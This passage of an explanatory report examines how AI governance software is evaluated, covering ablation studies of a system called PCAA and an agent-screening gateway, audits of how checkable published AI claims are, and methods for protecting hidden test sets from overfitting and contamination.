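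One remedy is to run every combination of parts and average each part's effect. In the table, adding the content scan gains 14 blocks if the destination check is off and none if it is on, an average of 7. The destination check also averages 7, and the two add up to the correct total of 14. This average is called the Shapley value. But each added part doubles the number of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four parts that used eight carefully chosen combinations out of 16, which was enough to separate the effect of each part from the effects of pairs.

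The combinations a developer leaves out of an ablation can matter a lot. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI research agents, includes an invented paper about a system with three parts, A, B and C. The invented paper gives results for six of the eight combinations, omitting the two with B on and A off. It claims that removing A hurts in every configuration, but the published results would be the same if B did just as well without A.

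A part can also look useless because a later part discards much of its output. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an investment agent in a simulated market by replacing its parts with perfect versions. Giving the agent perfect knowledge of the market's hidden state barely changed its risk-adjusted return. But the next part preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets, so better information was unlikely to affect the final decision. Alzahrani records such a null result as "unresolved" if a later part could have hidden the benefit.

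### What "off" means

A tester who switches off part of a system also has to decide what happens to the cases it used to handle. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured the effect of this choice on BARBICAN, their own research group's gateway, which screens AI agents' requests in several stages. One stage judges only borderline inputs, which made up 7,453 of the 25,000 in the test. With that stage switched off, the number of changed decisions varied by a factor of 56 depending on how its inputs were handled: 674 when they were treated as allowed, 135 when they were left unresolved so that a cautious default applied, and 12 when the gateway used its own fallback for an unavailable stage.

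Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then kept the stage in place but replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while always answering "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. These 152 inputs are the only ones whose outcome the stage's answers can affect. All 152 were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have beaten one that always answered "malicious".

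They therefore ask researchers to report three things with such an ablation: the mix of cases reaching the part and how many of them it can release, how the tester switched the part off, and the results of a run with constant answers. Wang reports none of these for PCAA.

### The three ablations of PCAA

Wang removed three parts in turn. The first, externality context, supplies facts about the boundary an action crosses, such as whether a destination is public. The second, approval enforceability, accounts for whether an approval can stop the action. The third, the integrity lane, protects the stored record against unnoticed changes.

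| Measure | Full system | Without externality context | Without enforceability handling | Without integrity lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Review rate | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| Manifest stability | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Proof closure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.708 |

Comparing the review rates with the accuracy losses gives more information than Wang's text does. Without externality context, the software got 12 of the 96 traces wrong and sent 16 to review instead of 28. The full system made no mistakes, so these 12 errors are the only decisions that changed. They could reduce the number of reviews by 12 only if each one took a trace out of review. All 12 were therefore actions that should have gone to a person for approval and did not.

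Without enforceability handling, the software made eight errors and sent eight more traces to human review. By the same reasoning, each error was an action sent to a person when the correct answer was something else.

A buyer would want to know whether the software allowed or blocked the 12 actions that skipped review, because allowing them would make it dangerous, while blocking them would only make it too strict. Wang writes that their risk came from crossing a boundary rather than from the type of command, which suggests that the software mistook them for routine actions and allowed them. Block precision would help settle this, since it would fall to 24/36, or 0.667, if the software had blocked all 12 and stay at 1.000 if it had blocked none. Wang publishes block precision for the full system but not for the ablations.

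It is also unclear how separate the first two parts are. Wang's formal definition of externality context lists ten facts, including approval enforceability. If the first ablation had removed all ten, one might expect it to send the same eight extra actions to review as the second did, but it sent none. Either the first run kept the enforceability fact or the two parts interact, and a run without both would help to show which.

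### Three seeds or twelve traces?

Each seed case appears four times in the benchmark, so twelve and eight errors are weaker evidence than they sound. If each seed fails in all four runtime families or in none, as seems likely from the totals, the errors come from only three and two of the 24 seeds, respectively.

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two systems on the same cases. It ignores cases that both systems get right or both get wrong, because these favour neither. It treats the remaining cases, called discordant, as coin tosses, as in the earlier comparison of PCAA with the static rules. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses exact coin-toss probabilities for fewer than 25 discordant cases and an approximation otherwise. When all n discordant cases favour the same system, the two-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this lopsided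 in either direction, is 2 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Ablation | Discordant traces | p-value if traces were independent | Discordant seeds | p-value on seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No externality context | 12 | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.25 |
| No enforceability handling | 8 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both results look strong if traces are counted as if they were independent, but inconclusive if seeds are counted instead. For the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, at least six seeds would have to change, all in the same direction.

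The seed column depends on the assumption that failures come in fours. This assumption is less certain for enforceability, because whether an approval can stop an action depends on the runtime. If the eight enforceability errors fell on eight different seeds, the p-value on seeds would also be 0.008. For externality context, all 12 errors fall on the seven seeds that require approval, so between three and seven seeds changed and the p-value lies between 0.25 and 0.016.

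The same problem appears in much larger tests. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed BARBICAN's memory of earlier attack patterns, 258 decisions got worse and 206 got better (p = 0.018). Many of their prompts were near-copies of one another, so they repeated the test on groups of similar prompts, and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.09).

Removing a part of BARBICAN could correct a decision or make it wrong, because the full system made mistakes. PCAA made none on its benchmark, so removing a part could only lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged. If Wang adjusted the software until every case passed, any part that affected a decision would look helpful, and even the p-values on seeds would overstate the evidence about new cases.

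The drops are still real. PCAA apparently gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so random variation in its answers cannot explain them. On those cases, the software needs the part that Wang removed. The p-value is relevant to whether the part would also help more often than it hurts on other cases of the same kind.

Readers can infer little about daily use from the size of the drop. Removing externality context lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on a set of cases that Wang built partly around external data transfers. If that context matters only for actions that cross a boundary, and these make up 1% of a company's traffic, removing it can lower accuracy there by at most one percentage point, though those few errors might still be the most damaging ones the company could make.

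### Is the third result true by definition?

Removing the integrity lane changed no routing decisions, but manifest stability fell from 1 to 0. A manifest here is material calculated from a stored record's contents, including a short digital fingerprint. Anyone who later recalculates the fingerprint can see whether the record has changed. Wang gives no formula for manifest stability and does not say exactly what the ablation switched off. If the integrity lane produces the fingerprint, removing the lane leaves nothing to compare, so the score must be zero whatever the test cases are.

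The value of 0.000 fits this explanation. If the part merely improved stability, removing it would probably leave a few of the 96 records stable by chance or by other means. The unchanged accuracy may also follow from the design, since a part that seals records after a decision cannot change that decision. Confirming this can still help catch programming errors.

A more informative experiment would leave the integrity lane on, alter some stored records and count how many alterations the software detects. Wang describes a replay function that looks for mismatched manifests and changed policies, but the published results include no such test. The test matters because ordinary performance scores are a poor way to judge a component meant to produce evidence. Bypassing the runtime check in Alzahrani's investment agent, for example, had no visible effect on the agent's results, although the check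 was supposed to provide evidence about the agent's decisions.

The fall in proof closure to 0.708 is harder to predict from the definitions. Proof closure appears to be the share of actions whose record reached a complete final state, so 28 of the 96 records failed to close, the same as the number of actions sent to review. Perhaps only records with a human approval need the integrity lane in order to close. Wang does not mention the match, and it could be a coincidence, but a developer could confirm or refute this explanation in one sentence without revealing a test case.

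### What the pattern adds to a perfect score

A headline score of 1.000 can come from a test so easy that no part of the software matters. Removing any one part would then leave the score at 1.000, though the same would happen if the parts were redundant. PCAA's accuracy changes in two of the three removals, so its benchmark exercises those parts.

A fault in BARBICAN's borderline stage made it worse than guessing at separating attacks from harmless inputs. It scored 0.392 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Repairing the fault raised the score to 0.855, but the share of attacks caught by the whole gateway fell from 80.7% to 80.3%, so someone looking only at the overall rate would have missed both the fault and the repair.

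Ablations also make a developer's account easier to contradict. Wang's full system made no errors, so every decision that changes in an ablation counts as an error. If Wang had reported 16 fewer reviews but an accuracy loss of only 12 traces, the numbers would have been impossible. The published figures pass this check, but as with the totals, carefully invented results would pass it too.

The larger weakness is that the same author chose the parts, the cases and the labels. Wang presents externality context as an important addition to the design, and "external egress" is one of the benchmark's six situation types. Suppose two seeds contain the same command, but one publishes to an internal page and is labeled "allow", while the other publishes to a public site and is labeled "require approval". Software without the destination information cannot tell them apart, so it must get at least one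 wrong. The resulting drop in score would confirm that the part works as intended on cases written for it, but not that an ordinary company needs it. An ablation, like a rerun, would also leave any wrong labels undetected.

Wang calls the three ablations "especially important" and does not say whether he ran others. The paper publishes none for assumption capture, for example, one of the design's five checkpoints. It also has no control ablation, in which a tester disrupts something else to a similar degree. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines this problem inside language models and concludes that researchers need such controls to distinguish a specific effect from general disruption. It also warns that accuracy is a coarse measure near its ceiling, and PCAA is near that ceiling.

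### How well researchers use ablations

Much of this discussion began with the complaint that researchers ran too few ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised papers that proposed many changes at once without showing which one improved the results. They cited work showing that a series of published gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning of settings. They cautioned, however, that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

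Reviewers now routinely ask for ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected reviews of about 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, between 2023 and 2025. Nearly half had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Filtering with a language model for concrete suggestions of new ablations left 5,960 papers, roughly a quarter of the total. For 41 of 50 papers sampled from these, the researchers accepted the suggestions and added the experiments. Developers therefore often come to agree that the ablations they chose on their own were incomplete.

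People also disagree about which parts deserve testing. Abramovich and Chechik gave people the method descriptions from ten papers and asked them to propose ablations. Measured against the papers' own ablations, the proposals scored an F1 of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

The evidence on quality is more worrying, though it comes from small samples. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audits 25 published comparisons from nine studies of models that transfer knowledge between data tables. Eighteen came with an explicit claim that a component carrying meaning improved predictions. To support this claim, a comparison had to remove that component while keeping the other information, the input format, the model and the training procedure the same. One met every requirement, 11 clearly failed at least one, and the other six were described too vaguely to tell. The audit does not estimate how common the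 problem is elsewhere.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences for AI agents, the sample closest to governance software. Sixteen were evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution. Only one evaluation fully explained what happened to the removed part's inputs, and none tried constant answers. The sample was not a systematic review and includes one of the researchers' own earlier systems.

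When code and data are available, an outsider can reproduce the full system's score before removing parts. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this for published models of biological cells. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also started by reproducing BARBICAN's recorded results, and they released a record of every decision. Outsiders cannot reproduce PCAA's full score. Wang could still publish more results without releasing a case, because PCAA's three parts give eight combinations and the paper reports four of them.

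## Surveys of how many published AI claims can be checked

PCAA is a single paper, but several research teams have examined larger collections of claims about AI systems to see how many an outsider could check. They found large gaps, though each team defined a checkable claim differently.

### Claims in developers' own documents

Two audits from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) address the question most directly. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation's context.

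If a governance vendor advertised that its software "stops 95% of risky actions", a reader would not know which actions count as risky, how the vendor ran the test or where to find the test cases.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, which are descriptions developers post with their models on the website Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated the claims on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Of the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the other 41.8% were in between. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

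Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1%, calculated by bootstrapping, which recomputes the percentage on many random resamples of the data. The ordinary formula for 412 unrelated claims gives almost the same range, so Mahule probably resampled individual claims. But the claims come from only 92 documents, and the share of supported claims in a model card probably depends on how careful its developer is. Such clustering would make the true range wider, as with PCAA's replayed seeds.

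ICML's public page for each audit gives only an abstract. Neither abstract includes the number of people who rated the claims, and Chaudhury's does not list the six fields of the rubric.

### Company promises and vendor forms

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they had signed. The commitments, first agreed in 2023, covered matters such as safety testing and security. The team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only information the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random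 would agree about half the time, so many of these judgements must have been difficult.

The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Some points required no evidence. For example, companies that don't build audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

Unlike PCAA's totals, one of the averages reported by Jennifer Wang and colleagues fails an arithmetic check. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The researchers scored 16 companies on three indicators for this commitment. Eleven companies met none of them, and none of the other five met all three. Those five could earn at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%, so the 22.9% cannot be right. Anyone can recount the scores because the researchers published each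 one with a justification and references.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI vendors tell public buyers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to answer 23 open-ended questions on a form called a FactSheet. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

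Vendors explained what their products were for fairly well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. They disclosed much less about performance. The form asks for current results, but 21 vendors gave none, and 18 of those 21 named a metric without giving a number. Others gave only an overall figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used public test data.

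Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so several vendors treated the form as a chance to advertise. They also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

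### Papers that describe or release their tests

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark were about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite, because the two teams had run the model with different software.

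They then checked how fully 12 well-known benchmark papers describe their tests. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for up to five fields: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks, which test multi-step tasks, averaged 0.38, while the other four, on simpler question sets, averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or fully specified the test environment. Even the better papers identified the environment by a label that its maintainers could later attach to a different version.

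Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which does not apply to the simpler tests, pulls the agent average down. But based on their published scores, removing that field would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, so the gap must come from the other four fields.

Safety researchers release their test data more often than vendors do. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of papers that test the safety of language models, found that 87% of the papers had available data, 68% had runnable code, and only 39% had code that ran without changes. Released labels can also be hard to trust. None of the 12 sets of malicious coding requests in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) came with a standard measure of how well labellers agreed on whether a model had refused.

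Papers on governance software range from releasing all their supporting material to releasing almost none. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on controlling robots, comes with public simulation code, configuration files and all experiment logs. *ATM* (2026) describes software that decides whether coding agents may write changes to shared code. Some of its evidence is public, some has identifying details removed, and some private records are available only on request. PCAA is near the closed end of the range because its cases are withheld.

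### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Study | What the researchers scored | What counted as success | Coders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 61 claims | A reader could validate the claim from the released information | Not given in the abstract | 21% |
| Mahule | 412 claims | The claim was well supported | Not given in the abstract | 38.1% |
| Jennifer Wang and colleagues | 480 company–indicator pairs | The company had published evidence of keeping that part of its promise | Two | 52% |
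| Kuehnert and colleagues | 39 vendor forms | The vendor gave some performance result | Two | 46% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 papers | The paper described how the test was run, with half marks allowed | One | 0.38 for agent tests, 0.66 for others |

The similarity between Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 0.38 and Mahule's 38.1% is a coincidence, because the first is an average mark for eight papers and the second is a share of claims. The choice of cutoff can affect a result more than any difference between developers. Counting the middle category as acceptable would have raised Mahule's result from 38.1% to 79.9% without changing any rating. Kuehnert and colleagues' 46% is particularly generous, because a vendor that reported "90% accuracy" on private data counts towards it, whereas Chaudhury would probably have failed the same claim.

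Coders can also apply the same rule differently to different papers. The Moghadasi and Ghaderi audit gave the paper on AgentBench, a set of agent tasks, full marks for reporting its model settings, but the paper on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, half marks. Both papers state how the model chose its words and how many attempts it had, but omit the software that ran the openly available models. The auditor treated this omission as decisive for SWE-bench and minor for AgentBench. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably raise or lower two or three scores.

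The samples also limit what a buyer can infer. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that their averages describe only the 12 papers they read. Neither team sampled governance software, so a buyer cannot conclude from Chaudhury's result that 21% of governance vendors' claims are checkable.

### A claim can be uncheckable and true

None of these studies measured how many claims were false. Jennifer Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they didn't find enough public evidence, even though the company might have kept its commitment privately. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Security is a legitimate reason for withholding some of the evidence, but it doesn't fully explain what is missing, since at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators on protecting model weights.

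Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that every zero in their audit came from an omission and that they found no false statement about how a test was run. This is weak evidence of honesty, because they read papers and documentation without rerunning the tests. They could have noticed a false statement only if it contradicted something else in those documents.

A claim can also be checkable and wrong. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers on AI in computer security, published between 2013 and 2022. They could run only 46% of the papers' code and data packages. Of the code repositories they tested, 20% gave the published results. The other results were not necessarily invented, because missing files and outdated software can also make a rerun fail.

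### Can a demand for proof weaken accountability?

In *Don't Trust the Process: When Verifiability Undermines AI Accountability*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn that cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying specific claims when outsiders have limited access to a system could weaken accountability. To build such a method, researchers must turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind this step are often unsound. A dishonest developer can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people will trust the developer more because its claim has been "verified".

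The vendor in the ten-case example with the mistyped label could use cryptography to prove that its software scored 80%. The proof would be valid, but the label would still be wrong. A buyer who sees a mathematical proof may be less likely to ask about the labels than one who sees an ordinary advertisement.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which supports such proofs, acknowledges that a certificate proves only that an action satisfied the rule someone encoded, not that the rule captures what safety or the law requires.

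The best reply is in *Position* (2026), which proposes that developers attach signed, machine-readable records to their AI systems. It accepts that bad inputs remain a risk but argues that such records make false claims "provable rather than merely disputable". In the ten-case example, a signed record of the cases would preserve the "allow" label on case 10. If the vendor later had to show the cases to an auditor, it could not quietly correct the label and deny the mistake.

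This reply works only if somebody can eventually compare the record with the facts. *Position* therefore treats the signed record as a minimum, to which regulators can add outside audits and spot checks. Paris and colleagues also want rigorous technical and non-technical verification, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Their objection is a good reason to require more evidence for a product than a proof, but it doesn't justify preferring an unsupported claim.

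### What better reporting forms would add

Researchers have proposed standard forms for reporting the information that these surveys found missing. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address the failures found in the audit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a run manifest, a small file that the test software writes automatically after each run. The file records their five fields, including the version of the scoring program, the number of cases and a count of each type of failure.

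Audits need documentation too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran safety benchmarks on two models and found that technical details invisible to readers could determine an audit's conclusion. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a form that covers the people and circumstances behind an evaluation as well as its method. Evaluators must justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They also report six things:

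- who they are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid, which Staufer and colleagues call integrity
- who reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on each component. They scored only how thoroughly each report covered a component, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. The average score was 0.86. Integrity averaged 0.15 because 17 reports had no information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Access averaged 0.35, and 13 reports had no information on it. Without these details, a reader cannot judge managerial or financial independence in IEEE's sense.

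The vendor claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" shows what the two forms would contribute.

| Missing information | Run manifest | Audit Card |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an accurate response | Version of the scoring program | Definitions and reasons for the chosen measure |
| How many questions the vendor used | Yes | Possibly, under method |
| Which model and settings the vendor tested | Yes | Possibly, under scope and method |
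| Who ran the test and who paid | No | Yes |
| What access the testers had | No | Yes |
| The questions and correct answers | No | No |

Either form would help with ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures, two of the three main failures in Chaudhury's audit. The third, missing access, would remain because a test can be described on a form and still be kept private.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect automatic reporting to help because the papers they audited had simply left information out. It could plausibly help researchers who forgot to record a setting, but it is less promising for vendors, many of whom left out their results even when the FactSheet called for them. Automatic checks will also miss false answers. The run manifest's checking program looks for missing fields and wrong data types, and would accept an absurd value for a model setting.

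Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe a similar "enforcement gap" in laws that require developers to disclose their training data. Outsiders cannot check some of the required statements. For example, questioning a model will not reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

Kuehnert and colleagues suggest treating a vague answer as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city considering the product could ask what the reviewers look for. Similarly, a buyer of governance software with a 90% score could ask to see some of the cases it got wrong.

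## Hidden test sets: what secrecy protects and what it costs

A vendor may refuse to show a buyer its test cases, and it may have a good reason. Only one of the four common reasons makes the published score more believable.

| Reason | How it arises in a test of governance software | Whom secrecy protects |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Published cases could end up in a tested system's training data or rules | The reader of the score |
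| Dangerous content | A case about malicious software may include code that works | The public |
| Privacy | Cases copied from a company's logs may name its customers | The people named |
| Trade secrets | Cases and thresholds may show competitors how to build the product | The developer |

Contamination can greatly inflate a score. Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. It had probably memorised the older problems.

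Dangerous content and privacy are legitimate reasons to withhold test data, but withholding it for those reasons does not make the score more reliable. Stanford's HELM project publishes almost everything but withholds some medical questions to comply with health data rules. A governance vendor with a few sensitive cases could likewise release the rest. Trade secrecy helps only the developer. Wang's worry that a full release would turn PCAA's benchmark into "an implementation playbook" seems to be mostly about trade secrecy.

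Secrecy protects a score from contamination only by people who cannot see the test cases. It does not protect against a developer that wrote its own protected corpus, because that developer can see every case.

### How a hidden test wears out

A test can lose its value even if nobody outside reads the answers, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone could exploit this in competitions like those hosted by Kaggle. Entrants receive questions without the answers, submit predictions, see how many were right, and can then submit again.

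Suppose every answer is yes or no. An entrant who hasn't read the questions submits many lists of random guesses, which score slightly above or below 50%. The entrant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and combines them by majority vote on each question. These lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the majority vote matches those answers more often still.

Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000. The inflated score would be about 58% after 500 random lists and 61% after 1,000, according to a standard approximation that is not in their paper.

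Honest developers can do something similar without meaning to. If a team keeps the changes that raise its score, some of them will have helped only by chance, on those particular test cases.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose revealing less. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. The following invented example uses a margin of one percentage point.

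| Submission | True score on the hidden cases | Score the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 72% |

The entrant cannot tell that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1 and submission 3 slightly worse. The random-guess attack relies on these small differences.

Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the gap between the best score it shows and the best performance any submission would achieve on new data. With n hidden cases and k submissions, the error under Kaggle's usual method can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the error stays below a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. If a competition with 4,000 hidden cases goes from 100 submissions to 10,000, the first expression grows tenfold and the second by about 11%.

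Because the Ladder's error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases, halving it takes roughly eight times as many cases, whereas halving the standard error of a single score takes four times as many. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error much below √(log k/n), so some loss of accuracy from repeated use of a test set is unavoidable.

These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed, because the entrants had not overfitted much. They suggest this is because entrants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

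The Ladder can also fail if one entrant opens several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

A competition needs only a ranking, but a developer usually wants to use a hidden test set to answer many different questions, such as whether a particular rule helps. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) first demonstrates the danger of this with data that contains nothing to learn.

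They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no program can predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Half the records were training data, and the other half were the holdout, the part reserved for testing. An imaginary analyst then looked for numbers that seemed related to the label in the training data and kept only those that showed the same relationship in the holdout. The analyst predicted each label by a vote among the 500 remaining numbers with the strongest relationship to it.

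The resulting program scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst, in double-checking every number on the holdout, had in effect run 10,000 small tests on it and then used the results to build the program it was supposed to test.

Dwork and colleagues propose placing an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, it works as follows:

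1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot work out its exact value. In the coin-toss experiment, this stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four percentage points.

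Under Thresholdout, overfitting uses up the holdout much faster than asking questions does. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative method, describes this cap on overfitting as a limitation.

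The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. For a developer to ask 100 questions, with a budget of one, and get every answer within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings from their proof for direct use, and 10,000 holdout records were enough in their experiment with looser settings. A corpus of 24 seeds is far too small for either the formal guarantee or the looser settings.

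### The developer of a protected corpus has no hidden test

The Ladder and Thresholdout both assume that one party keeps the answers and another builds the system. A developer that writes its own corpus does both, so it sees every case, label and mistake, much more than the overall scores Kaggle's entrants see.

If a developer fixes each failure and reruns the test until everything passes, its final score is a training result, comparable to what a Kaggle entrant would get if given the answers. The developer then has no hidden test, even if it keeps the corpus secret from everyone else.

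A developer can avoid this by giving up some of its access. Kaggle splits its hidden cases in two and uses one part only for the final ranking. A governance vendor could ask someone outside the development team to write and keep a second set of cases, and then run the finished software on it once. Buyers can therefore learn a lot by asking who could read the cases during development and how often the developer ran the software on them before the published run, neither of which PCAA's paper reports.

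### Comparing old questions with new ones

A new test of equal difficulty can show how much a familiar test inflates scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built such a test to compare with GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Their annotators wrote the test's 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

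The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also tested both sets on people. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, people averaged 4.1 of the old ones and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

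Some models nevertheless did worse on the new problems, with accuracy drops of up to 8%. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

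Even a model whose score dropped could have learned to solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the leading models did so well. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

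GSM1k dates from 2024, and both the test and the models are now old. A more recent comparison uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has many of the solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the test.

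| Part of FrontierMath | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Score | Problems whose solutions Epoch AI holds back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

If access to the solutions had helped, the model should have scored higher on the problems in the left half of the table. It did in Tiers 1–3, but in Tier 4 it scored much lower on them. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Results on such small sets also vary between runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same.

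This comparison is limited evidence of a clean score. Solutions were held back for only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so a difference would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant, and an effect as large as the worst one in GSM1k would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the text of all 290 problems, so the comparison can only test the effect of having the solutions. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI does not report checking whether the two groups of problems were equally difficult.

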